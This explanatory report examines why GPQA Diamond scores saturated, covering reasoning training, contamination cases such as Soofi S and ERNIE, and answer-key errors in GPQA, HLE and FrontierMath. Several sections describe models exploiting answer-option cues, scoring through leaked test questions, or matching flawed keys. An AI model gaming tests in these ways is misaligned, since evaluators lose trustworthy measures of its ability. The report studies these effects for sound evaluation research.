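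Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, though the evidence on age is modest. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Age did stand out in a regression that included all the properties and explained about 88% of the variation in S. But that figure measures how well the regression fits the 60 benchmarks it was built on, and a model with many predictors can fit so few cases closely without predicting new ones well. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the age effect to repeated optimization against a fixed target, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

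The finding that larger tests are less saturated partly follows from how the index is calculated. If GPQA's five scores from 2025 are held fixed and only the number of questions changes, S is 0.88 with 198 questions, 0.63 with 2,500 and 0.40 with 10,000. Writing more questions is still sound advice, because larger tests measure small differences better, but the association between size and saturation is not independent evidence for it.

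The study also found no sign that keeping test questions private prevents saturation. In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel call this protection a myth, but the data are too limited to support that claim. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a simple count of saturated benchmarks would not have shown a significant benefit, because that result would occur about 6% of the time if privacy made no difference. The finding also does not settle whether privacy limits contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data.

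The evidence on open-ended answers is better. The study compared 28 benchmarks that had fixed options with a similarly aged group of 31 that required free responses, and found no meaningful difference in saturation. With groups of that size, a difference of less than about 25 percentage points in the share of saturated benchmarks could easily have gone unnoticed. The result is a reason to doubt that GPQA would have lasted much longer without its answer options, though it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

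Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, but the crowdsourced ones were older on average, so the effect of expert authorship is hard to isolate. Expert authorship also doesn't always prevent saturation, since GPQA's top scores were bunched together within about two years of its release.

### When saturation is good news, and when to retire a test

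Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation is neutral in itself. If a benchmark is valid and covers a clearly defined ability, scores that converge near its ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. Saturation becomes a problem when scores converge because the test is too coarse to show differences that still exist.

The rise in GPQA scores from 39% to 96% is far more than sampling error could explain, and it reflects a real gain in answering hard questions whose answers specialists already know. But the remaining differences between the best models are too small to measure with 198 questions, so neither a half-point lead nor a tie is evidence of how two models compare at science.

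Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most harmful when a test has known validity problems, because people may assume that a question about what models can do has been settled. They worry especially about regulations that name fixed lists of benchmarks, because governments often can't revise the lists as fast as the tests become outdated.

The usual response to saturation is to retire the test. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators decide at the design stage what will trigger a revision, an expansion or retirement. Vals AI retired GPQA and keeps the old results for 138 model entries online. Retiring the test saves money and removes a ranking that had become mostly noise, but it also ends a consistent series of measurements.

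Saturation depends on which models are being compared, so retiring a benchmark makes more sense for the strongest models than for the rest. GPQA Diamond scores in the Vals AI archive range from 27% to 95%. Among the cheaper models, Qwen 3.8 27B leads GPT 5.4 Nano by 88.89% to 77.53%, a gap of about three standard errors. Diamond still separates these models easily, so a developer of small models has reason to keep using it.

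Another option is to keep the questions and change the scoring. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took eight strong models with similar scores on each of four older benchmarks and had an AI judge compare their outputs in a knockout tournament. The judge applied fixed principles and a checklist that became more detailed in later rounds. The resulting rankings agreed closely with those from comparing every pair, with correlations between 0.83 and 1.00, and the tournament needed about 12 calls to the judge per task instead of 28.

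That shows the tournament can replace comparing every pair while using fewer comparisons, but not that either method ranks the models correctly, because AI judges supplied both rankings. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in the group and so the closest to GPQA, the method spread the models' scores only 1.3 times as far apart as ordinary accuracy did. When every model answers a question correctly, an AI judge can compare only their explanations. That could be useful, since GPQA's usual grading ignores explanations, but the result would measure how well models explain an answer as well as whether they can find it.

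## What makes scores climb

A model's GPQA score can rise for at least four reasons. The model may know more science, or make fewer mistakes in problems that take several steps. It may have seen the test questions during training, which is called contamination. Or it may have become better at guessing the right option without solving the problem. More knowledge and better reasoning could also help a scientist with a new question, but contamination and better guessing raise only the score.

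Each cause of rising scores should leave different evidence. A model that knows more should do better on simple factual questions about the same topics. Better reasoning should help most on long problems that start from familiar principles. A model that saw the test questions in training should do worse on new questions of equal difficulty, and one that relies on the answer choices should do worse without them.

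### Better reasoning, and the jump from GPT-4o to o1

OpenAI's single-attempt scores by subject may help explain why accuracy jumped in September 2024. The table's last column gives the share of GPT-4o's errors that disappeared with o1.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 | 82% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 | 41% |
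| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 | 20% |
| All of Diamond | 198 | 50.6% | 77.3% | 26.7 | 54% |

OpenAI credits reinforcement learning for o1's higher scores. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that earns a reward. The company says o1 learned this way to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one wasn't working. OpenAI did not say which problems it used, but problems with checkable answers are the natural choice because a program can assign the rewards.

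In a simple version, the model writes eight solutions to the same problem, and a program compares each final answer with the key, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes each solution more or less likely, depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Even if nobody grades the steps, useful habits such as checking units or redoing a calculation become more common because they appear more often in solutions that reach the correct answer.

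If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. So this training is good at making a model reliable at things it can already do sometimes, but poor at teaching it new facts.

That could produce the pattern in the table. Many physics problems need a long calculation from a few well-known principles, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will solve the whole problem about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it will solve it about 90% of the time. Fewer errors per step would not produce such a gain on a question that depends on one obscure fact about an enzyme. OpenAI's results in mathematics also fit this explanation. On AIME, a contest for high school students that requires little specialist knowledge, single-attempt accuracy rose from 9.3% to 74.4%.

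The differences in gains between subjects are weaker evidence than they look, though. With 19 questions, a biology score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the true gain could have been much larger than 8 points. The 9-point gap between the physics and chemistry gains could also be due to chance. But chance can't easily explain the large gap between o1's scores in physics and chemistry.

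*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in other companies' models. It tested five reasoning models, including o1 and DeepSeek R1, on Diamond. All five did worse in chemistry and biology than in physics, even though they wrote more on those questions. The physics lead is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of OpenAI's training, but it could still be a quirk of the questions, since the same 198 were used.

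Balachandran and colleagues also gave each model five attempts at every question. When they counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, GPT-4o came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average score. Random guessing among four options would find the right answer at least once in five tries 76% of the time, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o already had the knowledge it needed and lacked only reliability. On tests with open-ended answers, such as AIME, the gap between these two scores was large.

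Questions like GPQA's suit this kind of training well because they are short and have settled answers. A program can grade a reply almost instantly, so a model can practice on huge numbers of similar problems. Problems with numerical answers are probably better training material than multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess earns a reward a quarter of the time and so reinforces some bad reasoning.

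### How test questions get into training data

Contamination can happen by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) describes such a case in the training of Soofi S. The developers wanted to include paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, and their software looked for files labeled "train". GPQA has no practice questions, but its publishers had released the whole test under that default label. So paraphrases of the test questions, including those in the Diamond subset, went into the training data in English and machine-translated German.

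The developers didn't notice that GPQA questions had leaked into their training data. While the model trained on that data, its Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no sudden jump. Other scores rose by similar amounts over the same period, including 9 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Outsiders found the leak by reading the training data, which the team had published. Droste and colleagues then withdrew their GPQA results. It is unknown how much of the 11-point rise came from the leaked questions.

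Test questions can also leak into training data in many other ways. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that questions from popular benchmarks often turn up in forums, blog posts and teaching material. Developers can delete exact copies, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data may remain. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, even found that some filters meant to select high-quality text tend to raise the proportion of leaked questions, perhaps because exam questions look like good educational writing. Keeping a test private prevents most of these leaks, although Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that it delays saturation.

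### Tests for contamination

The most common check looks for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that appear in both the training data and the test. *CHIMERA* (2026), which introduces a set of synthetic training questions, uses a typical version. It finds the most similar test question for each training question, where similarity is the number of runs the two share divided by the number of distinct runs in either. It then averages these scores. The average overlap with Diamond was zero for runs of eight words and for runs of thirteen.

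That rules out copying from Diamond into the new questions. It provides little evidence about paraphrases, because Soofi's paraphrased and translated items could have passed a check of this kind. It also doesn't show what a model had seen before it was trained on CHIMERA.

Without access to the training data, researchers have to look in a model's behavior for signs that it was trained on the test questions. One sign is that the model assigns unusually high probability to the test's exact wording, but it can do the same with ordinary text. Another is a drop in accuracy on rewritten questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated a test of this kind with 89 programming tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the originals and 68.0% on altered versions. The drop suggests that the model had adapted to the original tasks, though the altered ones may also have been harder. A third sign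 is that the model reproduces a wrong answer from the key, but researchers can use it only if they know which answers are wrong.

The strongest evidence of leaked questions comes from models that recite the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined four base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Each model got five solved examples and a GPQA question, and could keep writing after it answered. Another GPQA question counted as leaked only if the model then wrote it out in full, with all its options and the correct answer, without having been shown any of it.

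Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 34.6% of GPQA's main set. The other three models tested reproduced none of it, but this does not prove that their training data were free of GPQA questions. ERNIE also had the highest score, 59.15%, compared with 47.5% to 50.9% for the others. Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered its score to 32.81%.

That adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have answered some of those questions anyway. The published percentages allow a better estimate. They imply that ERNIE scored 76% on the leaked questions (118 of 155) and 50% on the rest (147 of 293), about the same as its rivals. If the leaked questions were no easier than the others, leakage added about 9 points to ERNIE's overall score, enough to account for its entire lead.

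ERNIE also missed about a quarter of the questions it could recite with their answers. A model can memorize a question and its answer and still get the question wrong when it appears in a different format.

### What happens when testers remove the options

GPQA lists the answer options, so a model only has to recognize the right answer rather than produce it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, had models write their own answers and used a second model to compare each one with the key. Without options, some questions are too vague or have several correct answers, so human annotators selected 126 Diamond questions that were specific enough and had a single answer.

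On these questions, scores dropped by more than 20%, and the best of the 17 models reached 60%. Rankings also changed, and Microsoft's WizardLM and Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell sharply. A benchmark that looks nearly saturated when models choose from answer options can therefore still have room for improvement when the options are removed.

Part of the drop in score when answer options are removed comes from losing lucky guesses. A model that can answer 60% of the questions without options would score 70% with four options if it guessed at random on the rest. If it actually scored 80% with the options, lucky guesses would explain half of the 20-point difference.

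The other half would come from information in the options. Chandak and colleagues observed that models usually work out an answer first and then look for it in the list. If it isn't there, they try again or consider each option in turn. This is legitimate, and a student would do the same. But the model learns from the list that it made a mistake, and a scientist working on an open question gets no such warning.

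Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, use the same correction to measure how much a model gains from options beyond luck. If A is its accuracy with k options and F its accuracy without them, the excess is

E = A − [F + (1 − F) / k].

In the example above, E is 10 points. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including Diamond, and found that reasoning models generally gained more from the options than other models did. One reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, beat guessing by 13 points even when it saw only the options and not the question. When models had to reason before seeing the options and then pick one immediately, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to how well they did without options.

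GPT-4 had the same four options as its successors, so cues in the options can help explain the climb in GPQA scores only if newer models use them better, which Raman and colleagues suggest they do. The size of the effect on GPQA is less clear, because their results pool all the benchmarks they tested and their fixed rules for grading written answers may have marked some correct answers wrong. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick answers from the options alone, and it scored 34% on SuperGPQA, a larger test partly written by AI, where guessing gives 10%. That figure doesn't carry over to GPQA, whose builders took explicit steps to avoid such cues.

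Later work shows that the effect of answer options depends heavily on the task. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions about scientific data, with and without four options. GPT-5.4 scored highest without options, at 58.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with them, at 69.5%. Guessing at random on the questions it had missed would have raised GPT-5.4's score to about 68.7%, but it scored 66.6% with options, so overall it gained nothing from them beyond what guessing would provide.

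That average combines large gains and large losses from adding options. On questions about the mechanism behind a result, the five closed models averaged 34% without options and 77% with them. On questions about cause and effect, however, GPT-5.4 scored 53% without options and only 41% with them. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) also found that removing options substantially improved reasoning models' scores on a test of how well they track what different people believe.

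### Does GPQA test knowledge or reasoning?

Researchers who use GPQA tend to describe it as a mixture of knowledge and reasoning, while critics see it as a test of specialized knowledge. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) lists GPQA Diamond under "knowledge-intensive reasoning", next to questions from medical licensing exams. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) says the questions often combine domain knowledge with logic.

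According to the same paper, chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, has not consistently improved GPQA scores. But a model that reasons badly gains little from reasoning more, and o1, which was trained to reason well, scored higher. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the critics' view that the questions don't require reasoning.

The most direct evidence that reasoning raises scores comes from running one model at different effort settings. Kimi K3 had the same stored knowledge in all of Epoch AI's runs, so its gain of about 8 points between low and maximum effort came from longer thinking. Some of that thinking may have been spent recalling facts or comparing the options, so the gain may not all come from reasoning in the strict sense.

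The scores of some small models also suggest that Diamond does not mostly test obscure facts. Small models tend to store fewer facts. Soofi S, which uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, trailed larger models in factual recall, and Droste and colleagues attribute this to its limited capacity. Yet some small models, such as Qwen 3.8 27B, do well on Diamond. Contamination could also explain their high scores, so this evidence is only suggestive.

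Most of the progress since o1 can't have come from physics, however. OpenAI's percentages imply that o1 missed about 45 Diamond questions, of which 33 were in chemistry and 6 each in physics and biology. The current record holder missed only seven or so questions in total, so its chemistry score must be at least 92%, up from 65% for o1. Chemistry questions often require both knowing how particular compounds react and following a chain of reactions to the end, so this gain could have come from knowledge, reasoning or both.

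Researchers could separate gains in knowledge from gains in reasoning by testing the facts on their own. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) does this by turning each relevant fact into a simple multiple-choice question. If a model answers all the fact questions for a problem correctly but still gets the problem wrong, its reasoning is at fault. Running this test on the chemistry questions with old and new models would show how much of the rise in scores came from facts that only the newer models get right.

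### What is still unmeasured for closed models

Better reasoning is the best-supported cause of the climb, at least for the jump in 2024. Wider knowledge very likely contributed too, but we don't know how much. Multiple-choice options clearly raised the scores of 2025's models, but the effect may differ for models that now score 96%.

Contamination is the hardest cause to judge. The clearest measurements on GPQA come from open models, because outsiders could read Soofi's training data and run ERNIE's base model. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally release neither the training data nor the base models for their leading models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls on developers to routinely report how they removed test questions from training data and how their models score when leaked questions are excluded. Such reports would help, though outsiders could not verify those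 from closed developers.

A better check would be to write and validate 198 new questions in the same way and keep them private, though this would probably cost about as much as the original project. If a model that scores 96% on the old set scored more than about 5 points lower on the new one, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but it could explain a smaller difference.

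## Wrong answer keys and the highest attainable score

A scientist who knew the right answer to every question on GPQA Diamond would probably still score below 100%, because some answers in the key are wrong or open to dispute. The grading program only checks whether the chosen letter matches the key, so it marks a right answer wrong when the key is wrong. The score this scientist would get is the test's attainable ceiling. The best models now miss only about seven questions, and without an estimate of the ceiling it is hard to know whether those misses are the models' mistakes or errors in the key.

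Stanford AI Lab sorts flawed questions into three kinds: those with ambiguous wording, those with a wrong key, and those that the grading software handles badly, for example by rejecting "$4.00" when it expects "4". Flaws also differ in how much they cost. A wrong key costs a perfect scientist the whole point. If two options are equally defensible and the key lists one of them, the average loss is half a point. A slip in wording that specialists can see through costs nothing, as with the quantum computing question whose intended answer a physicist could still work out. So

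ceiling = 1 − b(1 − m),

where b is the share of flawed questions and m is how often a perfect scientist would still pick the keyed answer on them. If 10% of the questions are flawed, the ceiling is 90% when m is 0 and 95% when m is one half.

### How many of Diamond's keys are wrong

The GPQA paper expects Diamond to contain some mistakes. It puts the share of questions with an objectively correct answer key between 74% and 100%, and guesses that it is near the top of that range. The 74% is the adjusted agreement rate for the full collection. Epoch AI has since estimated that at least 90% of Diamond's questions are valid.

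A low error rate is plausible because experts had to agree with the key before a question could enter Diamond. Suppose a fifth of the original questions had wrong keys, and an expert picks the keyed answer 25% of the time when the key is wrong and 70% of the time when it is right. Requiring two experts to match the key would keep about 6% of the questions with wrong keys (0.25 × 0.25) and 49% of those with correct keys (0.7 × 0.7), reducing the share of wrong keys from 20% to about 3%. Diamond's actual rule also accepted questions where one expert matched the key and the other admitted a mistake, so more errors could have got through, especially if some experts deferred to the question's writer.

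Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* briefly summarizes an independent audit of GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro. It reports that up to 12% of the questions had formatting errors, wrong answer keys or several valid answers. Top models scored about 98% on cleaned versions of the tests. The auditor concluded that flawed questions had limited scores on GPQA Diamond to 92 or 93%.

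The record score is now 96.4%, which rules out a ceiling that low. The 12% is also the highest rate across several question sets, so Diamond's may be lower. If 24 of Diamond's 198 questions (12%) were broken, a model with 191 right answers must have matched the key on at least 17 of them. That could happen only if the intended answer was still recognizable in most of the broken questions, or if the model had been exposed to the key.

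The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting questions that models miss raises their scores whether or not the questions were flawed. A model that misses 14 of Diamond's 198 questions scores 93%. Removing ten of those 14 raises its score to 184 out of 188, or 98%. The auditor's published reasons for flagging each question are much better evidence than the rise in scores, because a chemist or physicist could check them one at a time.

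### A score above the ceiling

Suppose ten of GPQA Diamond's 198 answer keys, or 5%, are wrong, and the right answer to each of those questions is among the other options. A scientist who answered every question correctly would then score 188, or 95%, which is below the record of about 191.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of model ability, and its method makes the oddity easy to see. It rescales each test so that random guessing scores 0 and, where it knows the error rate, the highest attainable score is 1. With a 5% error rate, the record on Diamond would become

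(0.964 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 1.02,

which is better than perfect.

The 5% figure may be too high. If none of the record holder's answers matched a wrong key, at most seven of the 198 keys are wrong, or about 3.5%.

Or the model may have matched some of the wrong keys by luck. Someone who picks at random on ten questions with four options will match the key on three or more of them about 47% of the time. But three matches are enough only if the model also got all 188 sound questions right. If it missed two of those, it would need five matches, and the chance of that is about 8%. A strong model is also less likely than a random guesser to match a wrong key, because the better it knows the science, the more often it will choose the correct option and lose the point.

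Some errors are predictable, though. A question writer may rely on a common misconception or drop a factor of two, and a model can reach the same wrong answer by making the same mistake or by working out what the writer probably meant. The GPQA paper expected that as scores passed the ceiling, further gains would increasingly come from predicting the writers' mistakes. That skill is different from the one people have in mind when they quote the score.

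The remaining possibility is that the model learned the wrong answers from leaked copies of the test. Researchers could check for this by correcting the keys and reading the model's reasoning on those questions. A model that had memorized the key would tend to choose the old answer even when its reasoning pointed to another option.

The simplest explanation for the record score is that around 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, since this requires neither luck nor leaks. But the error rate could still be 5% if the record-setting model gave the same wrong answer as the key on a few questions. The record is also the highest of many models' scores, and picking the highest favors lucky ones.

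### Why a filter against models collects errors

As GPQA scores rose, other groups built harder tests. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released in January 2025. Scale Labs describes it as 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, some with images, and says it was made because GPQA and MMLU no longer gave a strong signal of progress. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o1 scored only 8.0% on the test.

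The low scores were partly a result of how the questions were selected. Writers first tested their questions on leading models, and only questions the models failed went on to human review. This is an efficient way to find hard questions, but it also lets through nearly every question with a wrong key, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose writers submit 10,000 questions, 5% of which have wrong keys, and a filter keeps only the questions that models fail. The models fail 95% of the 500 questions with wrong keys, so 475 of those are kept. If the models solve 60% of the 9,500 sound questions, the other 3,800 are kept too, and wrong keys make up 11% of the 4,275 questions kept. If the models solve 90% of the sound questions, only 950 sound ones are kept, and the share of wrong keys rises to 33%.

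Bayes' rule gives the general result. With e for the share of wrong keys among submitted questions, p for the share of those that pass the filter and a for the models' accuracy on sound questions,

share wrong after filtering = e·p / (e·p + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

Filtering with better models removes more of the good questions but leaves the bad ones, even though the writers are equally careful in both cases. If a test maker keeps using this method as models improve, each new test will contain more errors unless human review improves at the same rate.

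Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts to get past HLE's filter, which kept only questions that the models failed to answer correctly according to the key. About 13,000 passed. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys and 95% of those passed, about 3,300 of the 13,000 questions, or a quarter, would have had wrong keys before any human review. The real share is unknown, partly because some attempts may have been new versions of the same question. Revising can also add errors, because a writer whose question the models keep solving can get it past the filter by making it harder or by making it wrong.

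The reviewers might have caught many of these errors, but Phan and colleagues told them they didn't have to verify a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. GPQA's validators had to answer each question without seeing the key, whereas an HLE reviewer could read a plausible explanation and approve it, which is a much weaker check on a question so hard that every leading model got it wrong.

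### How many of HLE's answers are wrong

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research directly conflicted with 29% of the answers (95% confidence interval ±3.7 percentage points). The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

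One of FutureHouse's examples was a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, for which the answer key gave oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms and predict that the element is a solid, and papers on the noble gases in terrestrial matter don't count it. FutureHouse blamed the requirement that questions defeat the models, which it thought had encouraged "gotcha" questions.

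Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. In their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Across all subjects the rate was 15.4%. They also showed that the rate depends on the method, since the 18% rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. That is just below the range of 25.3% to 32.7% covered by FutureHouse's margin of error.

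So the two sides disagree less about the questions than about how much dissent makes an answer wrong. Experts make mistakes, as GPQA's validators did, and published papers can be wrong. But a fair test of models needs answers that are more than defensible. If specialists who have looked into a question can't agree on the answer, marking a model wrong for siding with one of them measures very little.

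Researchers at Alibaba and its Qwen team, which develops language models, then reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and set aside 689 as uncertain (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). These counts overstate the problem for scoring, because some of the revised questions had faults only in the explanation, which graders ignore.

Their test results allow a better estimate. They ran the models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, and separately reported scores for the questions whose wording or answer had changed.

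| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The overall gain comes entirely from the questions that were changed, so dividing it by the gain on those questions gives the share that changed. For GPT-5.2 that share is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and the result is the same for most of the other models. Zhai and colleagues therefore corrected the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions, not counting any errors among the uncertain ones.

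The corrections raised every score by roughly 8 to 12 points and left these five models in the same order. When scores are low, wrong keys usually don't change the ranking because they lower every model's score. They affect the ranking more near the ceiling, where one or two bad questions can decide which model comes first.

Among the questions that failed the first check, about 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers were clearly invalid, while in physics and engineering the checkers marked most answers uncertain. One faulty medical question placed the cause of a complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye in the wrong part of the brainstem. A computer science question asked how often a large model should accept text drafted by an identical model. The theoretical answer is "always", but the key's answer was "less than always" because the chip can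 use different computing routines for the two models and get slightly different numbers.

### HLE scores in late 2026

HLE scores have risen even faster than GPQA scores did. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, compared with 8.0% for o1 in the paper that introduced the test.

A score of 74.2% may be close to the highest attainable. If a quarter of the questions are faulty, and a scientist who knew every correct answer matched the key on a fifth of those, about as often as the best models in the table, the ceiling would be about 80%. With the makers' figure of 15.4% faulty and the same matching rate, it would be about 88%. The 74.2% is also evidence that not all of the 689 questions the Alibaba audit classed as uncertain have wrong keys. If they all did, in addition to the questions already found faulty,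 the ceiling would be not much above 50%, and no model could reach 74% without having learned the key.

In response, Phan and colleagues announced HLE-Rolling, a version of HLE that they update, and HLE's makers later issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis now includes HLE-Diamond in its overall index, and *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) reported 68% on HLE-Diamond for Claude Opus 5.5. The 74.2% score came from a different model on a different set of questions, so the gap between the two scores doesn't show whether HLE-Diamond is harder.

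### FrontierMath's hidden errors

Mathematics benchmarks can contain errors too, even though a proof settles whether an answer is right. Expert mathematicians wrote the original problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath, and other mathematicians reviewed each one. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update on June 12, 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

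Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the three easier tiers and 12 in the hardest, and removed another 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems.

Earlier estimates of the error rate were far lower than 42%. When Epoch AI had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time, about one in twenty needed correcting. In a later analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be cautious. It concluded from this that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time, which had together solved 57%. With errors in 42% of the problems, many of the unsolved ones may have looked out of reach only because no correct solution could match the key.

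The second reviews may have missed so many errors because a reviewer who follows a long, convincing solution, rather than solving the problem independently, can overlook the same special case its author did. The later audit may also have counted smaller faults. Even so, the gap between 5% and 42% is a good reason to be cautious about any reviewer's estimate, including Epoch AI's 90% for GPQA Diamond. Model scores provide a second source of evidence for Diamond, since no model could match 191 of its 198 keys through knowledge alone if a large share of them were wrong.

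According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, much as corrections to HLE did.

### Who checks the key when models know more

Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI's FrontierMath Audit Found Errors in 42% of Problems* describes the audit as AI-assisted. Such audits are becoming hard to do without AI, because a mismatch between a strong model's answer and the answer key is now one of the best signs of an error.

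Errors in a hard test can go unnoticed for years and then become visible as models approach the highest attainable score, as the calculation behind HLE's filter shows. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong and a model always disagrees with a wrong key. If the model solves only 20% of the correctly keyed questions, it misses most questions anyway, and the chance that a missed question has a wrong key is about 6%. If it solves 95% of them, the chance is about 51%.

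When several models disagree with a key, they are stronger evidence against it than one model only to the extent that their errors are independent. In the same example, if three such models all miss a question, the chance that the key is wrong is over 99% if their errors are independent, but stays at 51% if they always err together. Models trained on similar data tend to miss the same questions, so the actual chance is somewhere in between, and auditors should prefer models from different developers.

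Zhai and colleagues used models to flag questions for review but left the final decision to experts, most of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate. Several models attempted each question eight times, and experts re-examined the questions that the models consistently failed. The models' agreement with a key did not count as proof that the key was right. The models' stated confidence was another clue, since it rose by about 2 to 11 points on questions with faulty wording once the experts had repaired the text.

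Models still had some influence on the new answers, because they suggested repairs and were given earlier models' responses to work from. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the corrected questions, but its overall score implies only about 24% on the rest. Wrong keys among the uncertain questions could explain part of that difference. Experts could also have contributed to it by accepting answers that models tend to give, which would make the corrected questions too easy for models.

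The audit also came from a company whose own models are evaluated on the test. The published results show no sign of favoritism, since Qwen3 Max gained 8 or 9 points, about the same as competing models. Zhai and colleagues released the revisions, so others can check them. But a developer that corrects a test privately could raise its own score by looking harder for errors in the questions its model misses.

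Even an honest audit can be biased in a model's favor if it checks only the questions the model missed. Suppose ten of Diamond's keys are wrong, and a model answers every question correctly except three, where its answer matches the wrong key. Auditors who check only the seven questions marked wrong will correct those keys, and the model will then score 100% despite three wrong answers. To find the other three bad keys, the auditors would also have to check questions marked correct, preferably a random sample and without seeing the model's answers.

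When a model's answer differs from GPQA's key, auditors face the problem that motivated the benchmark, which is how to judge an answer from a system that may know more than its supervisor. Giving an expert the final say doesn't help if the expert can't follow the model's argument. It is safer for auditors to change a key only when they can check the correction themselves, using a published measurement, a short calculation or a program they can run.

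In mathematics, a computer can do much of this checking. For a newer set of 68 problems, Epoch AI asks for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step, so the test needs no answer key. A person still has to check that each Lean statement matches the intended problem. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements, and Epoch AI warns that these may contain errors, although they have passed an initial review.

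## Does answering science questions show an ability to discover?

Even with a fully corrected answer key, a perfect score on GPQA Diamond would mean matching 198 answers that specialists already had. People who quote the scores often assume that a model that can answer hard science questions can also do science, which includes finding out things nobody knows.

### What counts as a discovery

A discovery is a true finding that nobody had before and that its finder can show to be true. A lucky guess doesn't count, because the guesser can't show that it's true. A student who works out a known law alone hasn't made a discovery either, though this may take as much talent as the original discovery did.

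*TruthInsightBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that analyze scientific data, says an agent has made a discovery if it forms a claim from data, others can test the claim independently, and the claim adds to what is known about how the objects under study behave. The definition doesn't require the claim to be true, and a null result can qualify. Graders look at the evidence, including whether the agent used controls to test competing explanations and whether future observations could overturn the claim. Grading the evidence is practical because no answer key exists for a new claim, but a well-supported claim can still turn out to be false.

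A discovery can be as small as the first measurement of a new compound's melting point or as large as the structure of DNA. The claim that a model can discover is therefore modest if it means making small findings with a scientist's help, and very strong if it means choosing and completing research projects alone.

### The argument from a score to discovery

People rarely spell out how they get from a test score to an ability to discover. In full, the argument goes like this:

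1. The questions sample what scientists know and how they reason.
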